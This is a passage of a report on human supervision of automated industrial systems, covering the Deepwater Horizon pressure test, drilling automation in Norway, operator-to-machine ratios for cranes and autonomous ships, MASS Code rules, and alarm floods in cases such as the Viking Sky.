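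According to witnesses, one of the drilling supervisors explained this as a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressing down on the closed rubber seal raised the pressure below it. A separate report by the National Commission's chief counsel found that experts agreed no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure would have removed the effect.

A BP supervisor insisted on a second test, using the kill line, a narrow pipe that also runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. The crew watched it for 30 minutes and saw no flow and no pressure, but the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. The two pipes led to the same space, so their pressures should have matched. At about 8 pm, the supervisors and crew nevertheless decided that the well had passed. The chief counsel thought something had probably blocked the kill line, perhaps a thick fluid that BP had made from leftover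 materials and never tested for this use.

The crew's check was fairly independent, since the kill line was a separate path with its own gauge. The kill line reading was falsely reassuring, and the crew accepted it over the drill pipe reading, which was correct. Under a rule that both gauges had to read zero, the test would have failed without the crew having to decide which gauge to believe. But neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and that day's instructions included no expected pressures or criteria for passing. The chief counsel concluded that the people involved had started by assuming the cement was good, then kept testing and explaining until they had convinced themselves.

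Nobody on the rig appears to have asked engineers ashore for advice. Shortly before 9 pm Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston who had the well's data on a screen, rang to ask how things were going. The BP supervisor on the rig mentioned a problem with the test and said they had resolved it. The chief counsel found no evidence of any further discussion. Hafle had much the same information as a remote supervisor would have, but he also had an explanation from experienced people on the rig.

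The crew then began to pump in seawater. They repeatedly switched the returning mud between pits and added mud from elsewhere, which made the volume hard to follow and obscured the signs of the kick. Between 9:01 and 9:08 pm, the drill-pipe pressure rose from 1,250 to 1,350 psi at a constant pump rate, when it should have been falling as lighter seawater replaced the mud. At 9:08 the crew stopped the pumps for six minutes to test the returning fluid for oil. The worker who checked for flow reported none, but the pressure rose again, and nobody seems to have noticed. The first explosion came at 9:49, and eleven people died.

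The National Commission could not establish which readings the crew were looking at, because the full record from the drillers' display system sank with the rig. The US Chemical Safety Board stressed in its summary (CSB, 2016) that, with the cement defective and the mud being removed, the open blowout preventer was the only physical barrier left, and that it could work only if people noticed the kick and closed the preventer in time.

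Endsley has cited the accident as a case of workers struggling to see and understand automated systems. The pressure test only partly fits that description, because the gauges were in plain view and the crew read them correctly but misunderstood what the readings meant. The chief counsel called the readings unambiguous, so a clearer display would not obviously have helped. It might have helped to write down, before the test, what each gauge should show.

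### How crews work with automated drilling in Norway

Norway has produced several detailed studies of how drilling crews work with automation. Johnsen, Holen and colleagues (2021) based the SINTEF report *Automation and autonomous systems* on a review of research, accident investigations and regulations, information from companies, and a workshop. They found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with users. The regulator that commissioned the work, then called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, noted in its summary that companies focused closely on efficiency but did too little to follow up training and changes in people's tasks.

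*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports interviews from the same project, so the two works are not independent evidence. The 27 interviewees were professionals connected with two automation projects, including drilling staff, suppliers and human factors specialists. In one case, three suppliers had provided the cabin screens, the process control and a robotic system, each with its own logic and design. Drillers found the combination confusing, especially when alarms sounded, and "too many alarms" was a common complaint.

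Drillers sometimes switched off automated functions that were fit for the job. Holen and colleagues suggest that the drillers either did not understand the functions or did not trust them. At other times, a system reached its limits and switched itself off, and the driller had to decide what to do next without understanding the situation well. Training came late in both projects, and some suppliers' staff thought that nobody would need it once the robots arrived. Because crews changed, untrained people went offshore to use the systems.

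The projects also had successes. One supplier built a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking manual control, and one project sent a team to the rigs afterwards to see how people were using the system. The interviews are good evidence of what users found difficult, but they cannot show how often those difficulties led to a dangerous mistake.

In October 2021, auditors from the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway spent five days examining automated drilling on the Transocean Enabler, a rig working for the oil company Equinor. They interviewed 13 people, watched demonstrations and read the companies' procedures and risk analyses. The authority's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) lists six breaches of the regulations.

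Several findings concern whether a driller could supervise the well. Transocean's local procedures did not describe the early kick detection system. The companies expected crews to use automatic mode by default, and some of the people interviewed thought the threshold for taking manual control was high. Most people aboard were unaware of the risks of switching between automatic and manual control. Those who had joined after the systems were installed had received little practical training, and Transocean could not show that it had analysed its alarms to make sure drillers could respond in time.

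Suppliers and crew had also made about 300 updates, fixes and improvements to the software since installation. The companies had mostly assessed whether each change was safe for the software, and could not show how they had dealt with the risk to the operation. A driller who had learned how the system behaved might therefore have been relying on out-of-date knowledge.

Staff described heavy workloads and pressure to be fast. People commonly stayed in the operator's chair for three to six hours at a time, and occasionally for a whole shift. The auditors saw 28 performance indicators that timed parts of the operation in minutes and seconds. A driller who stops the pumps for a flow check loses minutes on this kind of indicator. The auditors did not report that anyone skipped a check for this reason, but they did find that time pressure affected safe working.

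Equinor had required the automation in its contract and left Transocean to manage the operational risks, without verifying that Transocean was doing so. The auditors did credit the companies with consulting users early when designing the screens. Auditors look for breaches, so an audit tends to be more negative than a balanced study would be, and these findings come from one rig. Still, they show that an operator can have a kick detection system, a driller in the chair and responsibilities on paper while lacking much of what makes supervision work.

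Companies record so little about such weaknesses that it is hard to know how common they are. Ottermo and colleagues interviewed 37 people from oil companies, drilling contractors and suppliers, and found that firms systematically reported faults that stopped the rig. They rarely or never reported mix-ups over units or decimal points, wrong limits from another company, or crews avoiding a function because it tended to cause stoppages. Some interviewees worried that more reporting would distract the driller, so Ottermo and colleagues favour automatic recording.

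### Three scenarios for AI in drilling

Newer systems choose between actions in situations that their designers did not fully specify. *A technical perspective to human oversight in complex drilling automation systems*, by Rodica Mihai and co-authors at the Norwegian research institute NORCE, examines what this means for supervision. It uses three constructed "what if" scenarios, which Havtil summarised in 2026. These are useful for finding weak points, but not for estimating how likely each scenario is.

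When an autonomous system drills in real time on uncertain data, the driller may have too little insight into its decisions to intervene in time. For example, a fall in pump pressure might mean a hole worn in the drill pipe or gas in the annulus. If the software acts on the first explanation, a driller who sees only the action has no reason to suspect gas. A display that showed both possibilities, and how close the choice was, would give the driller a reason to check the flow.

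In the second scenario, AI controls the pressure in managed-pressure drilling while an operator supervises. The operator could lose track of the situation if they cannot see enough of the basis for the system's decisions. The flat pressure trace described earlier would be even harder to interpret here, because the software might be both moving the choke and changing its model of the well. The operator would need to see when the model changed and which measurements prompted the change.

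In the third, engineers use a language model to plan the well. The plan contains errors, and people who do not understand the model's limitations misuse it. The mistake may be in place before the driller's shift begins. Suppose the plan puts the pressure in a layer of rock 1 MPa too low. The crew uses the plan to choose the mud, and if the choke's target and the alarm limits also come from it, the control system and the alarms are both wrong for the same reason. The driller watching the screen would struggle to detect this common-cause failure. An engineer who used the original geological data to calculate the limits separately would have a much better chance.

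Mihai argues that people running the operation need to see uncertainties and actions, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand the systems' limitations, and that neither group benefits from being shown everything. Mihai also recommends Safe Mode Management, which puts the operation into a temporary safe state while the driller works out what has happened.

### When suppliers' systems disagree

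A modern rig may run software from several suppliers, each with its own data and its own model of the well. Mihai notes that these systems can assess the same situation differently, and asks how to detect and flag such disagreements automatically. Small differences in assumptions can cause them. In the 3,000-metre well, a 1% difference in the assumed mud density changes the calculated pressure at the bottom by 0.35 MPa. If the margin above the pressure in the rock is only 0.3 MPa, one system may report that the well is safe while another reports that a kick is about to start.

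The systems can also work against each other. One function might reduce the weight on the bit to stop it from sticking and slipping as it turns, while another increases the weight to reach a target drilling speed. At the panel Whitfield covered, Ryan Carroll of the oilfield service company SLB said that a system running one part of an operation can inadvertently create risk elsewhere, and that suppliers have no standard way for their systems to communicate. The IADC minutes propose a fixed hierarchy of actions. This would resolve the conflict over the weight on the bit, but it would not help the driller judge which pressure estimate was right.

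When two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, which can be useful for the driller to know. Their agreement proves little if both take their readings from the same faulty flow meter. A flow check can help to show which system is right, but the driller also needs a rule for what to do until then. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew carried on while two gauges gave contradictory readings.

Using a single supplier reduces the confusion. One project that Holen and colleagues studied did this, and the people involved thought it had made the work simpler. But one mistaken model may then drive the controls, the display and the alarms. Rigs that keep several suppliers could compare their estimates automatically, as Mihai suggests, but the driller would have to know what each estimate was based on to interpret a difference. Holen and colleagues were told that suppliers may have little interest in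 cooperating this way, because their systems are proprietary and they compete with one another.

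## How many machines one person can supervise, and for how long

Most drillers look after one well, but container terminals and shipping companies want one person to supervise several machines. How many a person can manage depends mainly on how often the machines need intervention and whether it can safely be delayed. Problems queue up when one person has too many machines, but an operator whose machines are very reliable has almost nothing to do and stops paying attention.

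### How terminals share out crane problems

When an automated stacking crane has a problem it can't resolve, it stops and sends a help request to the control room, where software assigns it to a free operator. The operator uses the cameras to clear the problem, returns the crane to automatic control and takes the next request, which may come from the far end of the yard.

In Hughes's *Off the dock*, Fredrik Johanson, head of sales at ABB's ports business, said that one remote operator can supervise up to 25 automatic stacking cranes at a time. This figure is a maximum claimed by a supplier. Thomas Rucker, who managed operations at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama, said in the same article that the stress on operators depended on how many moves the cranes completed fully automatically, but he gave no ratio.

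The operator's workload depends heavily on that share, as some rough figures show. Suppose one operator supervises 25 cranes, each making 15 moves an hour (375 in total), and needs 90 seconds to clear a problem. An operator who is busy no more than 70% of the time can clear 28 problems an hour, so the cranes must complete about 93% of their moves unaided. If they completed only 85%, one hour's problems would take 84 minutes to clear.

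Cranes wait less for help when operators share a queue. Suppose problems arise at random and take 90 seconds on average, some much longer than others. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of three and a half minutes when an operator works alone and is busy 70% of the time. If two equally busy operators share a queue, the wait falls to just under a minute and a half. With four, it falls to about half a minute, because somebody is usually free when a colleague is stuck on a long job. Sharing also makes breaks easier to arrange, since colleagues can cover for each other.

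One operator can't easily supervise several quay cranes at once, because an operator still steers part of each lift. According to Henriksson, the checker, who records the containers as they come off the ship, can cover more than one quay crane from an office.

A stacking crane that needs an operator's help can usually wait because it has stopped. A few minutes' delay slows the terminal's work a little and keeps a truck driver waiting. A ship, however, may still be moving towards whatever triggered the request for help.

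### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers use a simple formula, known as fan-out, to estimate how many machines one person can handle:

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it ready to run unattended again. If a ship can run for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the operator has time for nine other ships before the first needs help again. The estimated number of ships one operator can supervise is therefore 27 / 3 + 1 = 10.

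Planners of autonomous shipping reached a similar figure. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, reports that MUNIN, a research project on uncrewed ships, envisaged one operator monitoring six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. Zhang and colleagues describe this "six-ships concept" as inspecting each ship for about ten minutes every hour. The fan-out formula gives the same number, 50 / 10 + 1 = 6. But six ten-minute inspections fill the hour, so an operator who finds a problem on the second ship will be late for the other four. Zhang and colleagues doubt that present displays support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed ship.

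The formula's estimate also depends heavily on how long it takes to switch between ships. The operator has to work out where the next ship is and what is around it. If that takes two minutes on top of the three minutes of useful work, the estimate falls from 10 ships to about 6.

Neglect time is hard to define when a fault can grow unseen. Unless the driller can trust a detection system to raise the alarm, they can leave the well for only as long as a kick can safely go unnoticed, and a kick can push an extra cubic metre of mud out of the well in five minutes. This limit applies even if the rig drills for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the driller's attention while the crew adds pipe, a schedule that by itself would suggest one driller could run six rigs.

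### When several ships need help at once

The fan-out formula assumes that no two machines need help at the same time, but with real ships such overlaps are common, even when their problems are unrelated. Suppose each of 10 ships needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that none needs help at a given moment is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability that exactly one does is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 26% of the time.

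| Ships per operator | No ship needs help | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| 6 | 53% | 35% | 11% |
| 10 | 35% | 39% | 26% |

Going from three ships to six doubles the operator's average workload, but makes it about four times as common for more than one ship to need attention at once. A company that judged the change by how busy its operators were would underestimate the added risk.

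The true figures are likely to be worse, because ships' problems often have the same cause. Ten independent ships would all need help at once about one ten-billionth of the time, but ten ships in the same fog bank might all need help until the fog cleared. Marit and Therese, two of the three ships supervised from Horten, shuttle across the same fjord, so bad visibility for one is probably bad visibility for the other. A faulty software update could also affect a whole fleet at once.

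A network fault can cut off every machine in the pool. Rucker told Hughes that drivers in a manual yard can keep working by radio at a reduced rate when the terminal's software fails, but when an automated yard loses its connection to a crane, "you are at full stop". Stopping is acceptable for cranes, though operators will face a long queue when the connection returns.

A centre therefore needs spare people as well as a good average ratio of operators to machines. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for road vehicles, cites earlier researchers who asked how many extra operators a group of N vehicles needs when one requires a takeover. Their upper limit was N − 1, one for every remaining vehicle. A centre that needed that many would save very little by sharing operators. The SEAMLESS project's plan to pass simultaneous problems to a second crew needs fewer spare people, but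 it fails if the second crew is busy with its own ships in the same fog.

*Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes an arrangement closer to that of the crane terminals. In its "many-to-many" concept, several operators share several ships, and software assigns tasks according to how much each person can handle. The concept assumes that the ships no longer need permanent supervision and that people intervene only in very rare situations, which isn't true of today's ships.

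The ship can also give an operator who is busy elsewhere more time to respond. Christensen and colleagues designed their system to choose one cautious manoeuvre while it waits for the operator, partly to make supervising several vessels feasible. They tested it on a single vessel, so they have not yet shown how it performs when two ships are waiting for the same operator.

### Experiments with one ship and with several

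The most direct experimental evidence comes from NTNU's Shore Control Lab. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people, some of them professional navigators and the others video game players. They supervised simulated autonomous ferries, and the researchers varied five things:

- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
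- whether the participant watched for 5 or 30 minutes before anything happened
- whether there were one or three vessels
- whether the participant had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with the problem
- whether software offered support with the decision

Each participant dealt with two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to notice the problem and take control without a prompt.

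People performed worse when they had three vessels instead of one, less time, or no decision support. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall, and Veitch and colleagues concluded that both groups had skills that carried over to the task. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance.

The comparison between supervising one vessel and three is useful because the researchers assigned participants at random. But each group had only about sixteen people, and with only two conditions we can't tell whether performance drops steadily with each extra ship or collapses at some number. Participants also knew they were in an experiment and could expect something to happen during the session, unlike an operator on a real night watch.

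The difference between the two events matters for staffing because an operator who works from a queue of requests deals only with problems that the automation has detected. If nobody watches the ship between requests, nobody will notice a boat that its software has missed. Terminals can accept this risk where fences keep people away from the cranes. A company that does the same at sea loses much of the independent check that a watching navigator provides.

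Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, recorded where people looked while supervising three ships. Eight experienced navigators, four of whom were working as vessel traffic operators, watched a simulated crossing of the Oslo Fjord for about 12 minutes. Five of the six with usable recordings looked mainly at the map and less at the ships' video. When a leisure boat came into conflict with one ship, it was visible on the map but not on the ship's camera for more than two minutes. The participants with good recordings then turned towards the video. Høstmark and colleagues associate this with rising stress, though participants may simply have expected the boat to come into view.

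During the encounter, five of the six participants looked mainly at the area around that ship and the boat. This is sensible with one ship to protect, but with three it leaves less attention for the other two. About a minute later in the scenario, another of the ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at 10 knots. The researchers call for more work on this risk of tunnel vision. Because the scenario was a recording, participants could only say what they would have done, so it tested attention but not the harder job of controlling one ship while keeping track of two others.

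Neither experiment tested as many as MUNIN's six ships. *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, a student thesis, divided 13 participants into groups monitoring one, three or six vessels. It noted that there was little empirical research on the maximum number one person can monitor, but its own groups of four or five people were too small to settle the question.

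### When there is too little to do

Porathe argues that a mature autonomous ship must run by itself 99% of the time. If one operator supervises 10 ships that each need help 1% of the time, two or more will need it at once only 0.4% of the time, but the operator will have no ship to help for 90% of the watch.

Long quiet periods reduce vigilance, as Bainbridge warned. They also make checking seem pointless to a supervisor who has checked the automation a thousand times and found it right each time. This is how more reliable automation ends up getting less attention, as Endsley observed.

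After several serious collisions between crewed merchant ships, Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch wrote that people make poor monitors and find other things to do when under-stimulated, according to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026). The investigators also found that people can be reluctant to use the functions that would alert them to danger. A watchkeeper ashore has even less to hold their attention, because they feel no motion and see the ship's surroundings only on screens.

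Boredom can also affect health. Linington (2019), in *Maritime malaise*, describes a study by French maritime doctors who feared that automation was turning seafarers into "machine minders". They warned of lapses in attention, and of more smoking, drinking and eating disorders. Operators who go home after each shift may avoid some of these problems because they don't spend their free time confined to a ship.

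Despite these warnings, boredom did little harm to performance in Veitch and colleagues' experiment. But the longest wait was 30 minutes, about the point at which Bainbridge expected effective visual attention to fail. Ship's officers commonly stand watches of four hours or more, and operators on the Transocean Enabler spent hours at a time in the chair, though drillers at least have regular work to do. The experiment can't show that such long periods are safe.

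Skills fade over months and years, so their loss is harder to study than boredom. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have lost their ship-handling skills could steer entirely by hand. He suggests simpler commands, such as setting a heading and speed or dragging the planned route to a new position on the chart. These commands reduce the skill needed to take over, but the operator still has to judge where the ship should go.

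Having one team supervise several machines can help by giving each person more practice at intervening. Suppose a ship needs one serious intervention a year and five people take turns in the control-room seat. If they supervise one ship, each person intervenes once every five years on average. If they supervise ten, each intervenes about twice a year, which is ten times as much practice but still not much.

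### Rotation, useful work and practice

Porathe proposes mixing busy and quiet duties within a shift. An operator might supervise one ship entering port for part of the day and several ships in open water for another part. Companies could plan most of this in advance, since they know the routes and the usual traffic. The ship's software would also have an expected operator response time for each kind of duty. This mix is a sensible way to avoid both overload and boredom, but it comes from a concept paper and still needs a trial over full working shifts.

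Rotation has a drawback too, because each new operator has to learn the situation. If operators changed places every 30 minutes and needed five minutes to catch up, they would spend a sixth of the shift catching up. Those minutes may not matter much on the open ocean, but in a narrow channel it is probably better for the same person to stay until the ship is through.

Another remedy is to give operators something else to do. Hughes reports that Konecranes, another crane manufacturer, wants its remote operators to take on planning, troubleshooting and office work. This suits a stacking-crane operator who only has to answer requests, but is less suitable for a ship's operator who is supposed to notice what the software has missed. Paperwork would distract that operator from watching the ship.

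Work that involves the ship itself is more promising. An operator could regularly compare positions, which the Royal Majesty's officers neglected to do, or predict what the ship will do at the next turn and see whether it does. Each task produces a result that a colleague can check. A task that only proves somebody is awake, such as pressing a button every few minutes, produces no such result, and people can learn to do it without thinking.

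Simulator practice helps more with the loss of skill than with the loss of attention. An operator can practise taking over one ship while two others need watching, which would be dangerous to rehearse at sea. The MASS Code calls for remote operators to take part, as appropriate, in the drills required for their ships. A centre that runs several ships would also need drills with two simultaneous emergencies, and unannounced drills would test readiness better than scheduled ones.

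These remedies could help a person stay useful through a quiet watch, but none has evidence that would justify a particular maximum length for the watch. A company could start with short periods at the screens and lengthen them only if unannounced tests showed no decline in performance.

### What companies save

Moving a navigator ashore saves the cost of a cabin and meals, but staffing one control-room seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A company may therefore save little on wages if every ship has its own seat. Sharing a seat among three ships would require a third as many people for that job. Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at SINTEF, told Krogness that ships have to become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. Krogness also cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of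 about 89,000 ships' officers by 2026, so companies may want to share operators even where wages are not the main concern.

In the three-ship trial at Horten, Kongsberg Maritime has moved only the chief engineer's job ashore, and the bridge teams still navigate. Kongsberg expects Yara Birkeland's crew to fall from three to two when the technician moves ashore. Sharing an engineer between ships is an easier first step than sharing a navigator, because many machinery faults develop slowly and leave time to consult the crew. A successful trial would therefore be good evidence that ships can share an engineer, but much weaker evidence that one person can navigate all three.

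Crane suppliers also promise savings, but some of their figures assume ideal conditions. Konecranes and ABB both told Hughes that remote operation could make crane operators about 25% more productive. Hughes also reports that operators in manual yards can lose 20% of the day to idle time. Eliminating all of that idle time would raise output by 25%, because operators would work 100% of the day instead of 80%, but Rucker said that some idle time would always remain. His terminal also needed more technicians at first, which offset part of the saving.

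*Can remotely operated cranes solve recruitment challenges due to crane operator shortage?* (2025), a SINTEF study, looks at container ships on the Norwegian coast. Many small ports there have no suitable cranes, so the ships carry their own, with crane operators in the crew. Companies struggle to recruit these operators, who have no lifting to do while the ship is sailing. The study simulates the schedules of the shipping company North Sea Container Line to see whether fewer operators could serve the fleet from a shore centre.

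Suppose four ships each spend 30% of their time loading and unloading, at independent times. Two remote operators, each handling one ship at a time, would be enough about 92% of the time and would replace one person aboard each ship. For the remaining 8%, a ship would have to wait at the quay or the company would have to change its timetable. Bad weather could delay several ships and bring them into port together, so the real figure might be lower than 92%.

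Each operator in this scheme still controls only one crane at a time, so they don't have to divide their attention among several ships. The saving comes from the hours a ship spends at sea, when its operator can work another ship's crane. This also keeps operators in practice, because they spend more of their working time lifting. They would still need good cameras and a reliable connection in every small port.

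### One control centre with several ships

The International Maritime Organization's MASS Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Under paragraph 5.9.4, a centre that operates several ships should have a separate minimum safe manning document for each ship, which officially states how many qualified people that ship needs. The centre should also have a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, approved by every national administration that issued one of the documents.

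The master plan for the whole centre matters because separate documents for each ship could hide a shortage of staff. Three ships might each require one navigator ashore, and the company might name the same person for all three. Each ship's document would look complete, and only the master plan would show that the person had all three ships at once. If the ships fly different flags, several administrations have to accept the same arrangement.

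Under paragraph 6.4.2, if an administration has approved a centre's operators to control one ship and the company adds a second, "it may be necessary to review the approval assumptions". This is weaker than requiring a new approval each time. But the paragraph also calls for the company to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment if the addition changes how it has said the ships will operate. With two ships, demands on the operators can overlap for the first time, so the original assessment is unlikely to still be complete.

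The Code does not forbid one person from being master of several ships, though each ship should have only one master at a time. If anyone is aboard a ship, its master should be there too, so a master ashore can take charge of several ships only if nobody is aboard any of them. In an emergency, the master and other dedicated operators should be able to control the affected ship until the emergency is over. Somebody else then has to look after the master's other ships. Under paragraph 5.9.6, administrations should consider emergencies when they decide how many people are enough.

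An administration could make that decision on better evidence by asking for the centre's records. A log of when each request for help started and finished would show how often two ships needed the same person at the same time and how long the second one waited. The company could then use those times to estimate the effect of adding a third ship before assigning it to the operator.

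## Alarms, watches and handovers

When several people share a fleet, one has to deal with each alarm while the others watch the remaining ships. If the centre has not decided who does what, two people may respond to the same alarm, or each may assume the other is handling it.

### One alarm in a centre with several ships

Chapter 13 of the MASS Code, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), lists events that should raise an alert for operators supervising ships from a remote operations centre. One is a system nearing the edge of its operational design domain, as a ship's cameras might in fog. Others include the loss of a backup system, a power or software failure in the centre, and entry into a fallback state. The most serious is a ship that has left its operational envelope and cannot enter a fallback state.

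An alert from a ship sounds at the desk of the operator in charge of that ship's navigation. Other desks may show it for information, but nobody can silence or acknowledge it there, so a colleague who doesn't know the situation can't clear it. An operator can judge some alerts only with the information on the display that raised them. JRC's *JAN-7202*, a manual for ships' equipment, puts these alerts, including danger of collision, in category A. For category B alerts, the information on a general alert screen is enough.

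Acknowledging an alert shows every relevant desk that somebody has seen it, but not that anybody has solved the problem. If nobody acknowledges it, the system should call someone else. In the equipment that ManualsLib's *List of Alert escalation* covers, an off-route alarm calls a backup navigator after 30 seconds. Chapter 13 sets no such time limit. Porathe's proposed emergency display would also count down to the ship's own manoeuvre, so that the operator knows how long they have to choose a different one.

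The operator now wants to concentrate on the ship in the fog. Under paragraph 13.4.2, a desk that handles several ships should be able to sort alerts by ship and delegate selected ships' alerts to another desk. The operator passes two ships to the colleague, who now has five. If the colleague is on the radio and doesn't notice, nobody is looking after those two. Chapter 13 does not require the second desk to accept the ships, so a careful designer would keep their alerts sounding at the first desk until the second accepts them. Conventional bridge equipment already has a status for this, and *Bridge alert management*, a UK government recommendation, lists it as "responsibility transferred".

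The same recommendation lists three priorities, in descending order of urgency: alarms, warnings and cautions. Under paragraph 13.4.4, abnormal conditions that concern more than one ship should count as alarms, so the fog should be treated as an alarm if it spreads to a second ship.

The master should also receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. This could burden a master ashore who is responsible for six ships and would soon stop noticing a stream of minor cautions. The Code appears to allow a sensible compromise, in which the master's screen shows every alert but routine ones sound only at the operator's desk.

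### How many alarms a person can handle

An alarm should indicate a problem that requires the operator to act, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics*. The international standard IEC 62682 and the industry guide EEMUA 191 set out the usual limits on the number of alarms, which come from refineries and chemical plants.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that EEMUA 191 allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, or ten minutes for each. Emerson, a supplier of control systems, gives typical targets in *Alarm management by numbers*. These include an average of fewer than 12 alarms an hour across all priorities, with about 5% of them high priority. At 12 alarms an hour, an operator would get a high-priority one about every 100 minutes.

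These limits apply to each operator, not each machine. An operator with three ships can therefore accept only four alarms an hour from each.

Such rates are achievable on land. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports that about a third of 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants averaged less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Alarm rates on ships are much higher. For *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2025), Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch surveyed 65 officers on 15 ships and analysed engine-room alarm logs from 11 of the ships. The table compares their results and two hourly averages from Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) with the usual targets.

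| Measure | Target | Found on ships |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | 105 on one large cruise ship, 77 on another |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 21 on the best ship, 4,691 on the worst |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | 5% or less | 12% to 90% |

The researchers chose ships with good safety records, so other ships may have higher alarm rates. But the highest rates come from cruise ships, where even the spa pool's treatment plant sets off alarms in the engine control room. An uncrewed cargo ship would have less equipment of this kind. Two of the passenger and vehicle ferries also met the target for average alarm rates.

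Ship bridges have their own alarm standard, IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010). Schliemann-Haug and colleagues counted alarms on two cruise ships that complied with it. During a calm night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, one ship's bridge received 163 alarms in 2 hours and 41 minutes, mostly from the radar and the electronic chart. The officers, who navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, guessed afterwards that there had been 50 to 70. An operator ashore can't look out of a window, and at that rate three ships would produce an alarm about every 20 seconds.

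Chapter 13 of the MASS Code tells designers to follow the principles of the same bridge standard and to keep the number of alerts down, but it sets no maximum rate. The Gibraltar passage suggests a centre could comply and still overwhelm its operators with alerts. The authority approving a centre could close this gap by setting a maximum alert rate per operator and asking for the alarm logs.

### The alarms on the Viking Sky

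On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost propulsion in a storm off Norway and drifted to within a ship's length of running aground, with 1,374 people on board. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) concluded in its *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) that the generators had shut down because their tanks held too little lubricating oil for such rough seas.

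Porathe recounts that the generators had set off 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine that morning, each of which cleared within seconds. These were real warnings, but the gauges behind them were inaccurate, so they looked just like false alarms. Mariners discussing the accident in the forum thread *The Viking Sky Accident Report Finally Came Out* quote the investigators' finding that the engineers had gradually lost confidence in the gauges and no longer trusted a level alarm to reflect the actual oil level.

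When the power failed, about 1,000 alarms went off in ten seconds. Reading each one for five seconds would have taken an engineer 83 minutes. The crew took about 14 minutes to start adding oil and 39 to get both propulsion motors working. According to one contributor to the thread, the alarm system gave an open refrigerator door the same priority as low engine oil. The contributor also notes that it logged the engine shutdowns several seconds before the conditions that caused them. This order would have misled an engineer who looked for the cause at the start of the list.

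NSIA found that the design of the alarm system had probably made the engineers less effective. It also blamed the fact that the crew had never drilled a recovery without a standby generator. Nobody can say how much of the 39 minutes was due to the alarms, partly because the ship did not record sound in the engine control room. NSIA recommended an international standard for engine-room alarms, like the one that already exists for bridge alarms.

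An alarm flood, as process engineers usually define it, begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. In the survey by Schliemann-Haug and colleagues, 38% of engineering officers said that in a major upset they always had to accept alarms without time to read and understand them. On one ship, two engineers had to stop all other work and acknowledge alarms one at a time to silence the noise so they could think.

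Grouping related alarms would help. A blackout stops hundreds of pumps, fans and heaters, and each may raise its own alarm although the crew has only one problem. Under Chapter 13, each situation should raise no more than one alert where practicable. The screen could show "blackout" and the likely cause at the top, with the expected consequences collapsed below. But the software should keep anything unexpected in view. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues point out that when a safety system correctly shuts equipment down, the resulting flood of alarms can hide a device that failed to shut down.

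### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Frequent false or irrelevant alarms do harm even before anything goes wrong. Lloyd's Register reports that researchers observed 42 alarms as one cruise ship left port, and that a watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in all. Some of those the researchers did not observe came too close together to notice. Others made no sound because the watchkeeper had previously silenced them without acknowledging them, and that system did not sound such alarms again when the problem returned.

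The captain of one of the world's largest cruise ships wrote to Schliemann-Haug and colleagues about the alarm that warns when the ship leaves its planned route corridor. During arrivals it sounded every 10 to 15 seconds from 12 displays that were slightly out of sync, and the helmsman couldn't always hear orders over it. The captain worried that the bridge team would miss an important alarm.

Much of this noise has ordinary causes. One of the researchers spent seven days on a cruise ship fixing six of its ten most frequent alarms, which had accounted for about 21% of the total over the previous six months. Two low-temperature alarms came from incorrectly installed valves, which made their controllers do the opposite of what they should. Switching those alarms off would have left the fault in place.

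On 22 January 2018 a gas well in Oklahoma blew out and caught fire, and five people died in the driller's cabin. Two drillers had switched off the drilling rig's alarms. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), in *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9*, found that the alarm system had been off for almost all of the 14 hours before the blowout. During that time the well gained about 33 m³ (207 barrels) as gas flowed in and expanded. Company policy called for an alarm at a gain of 0.8 m³.

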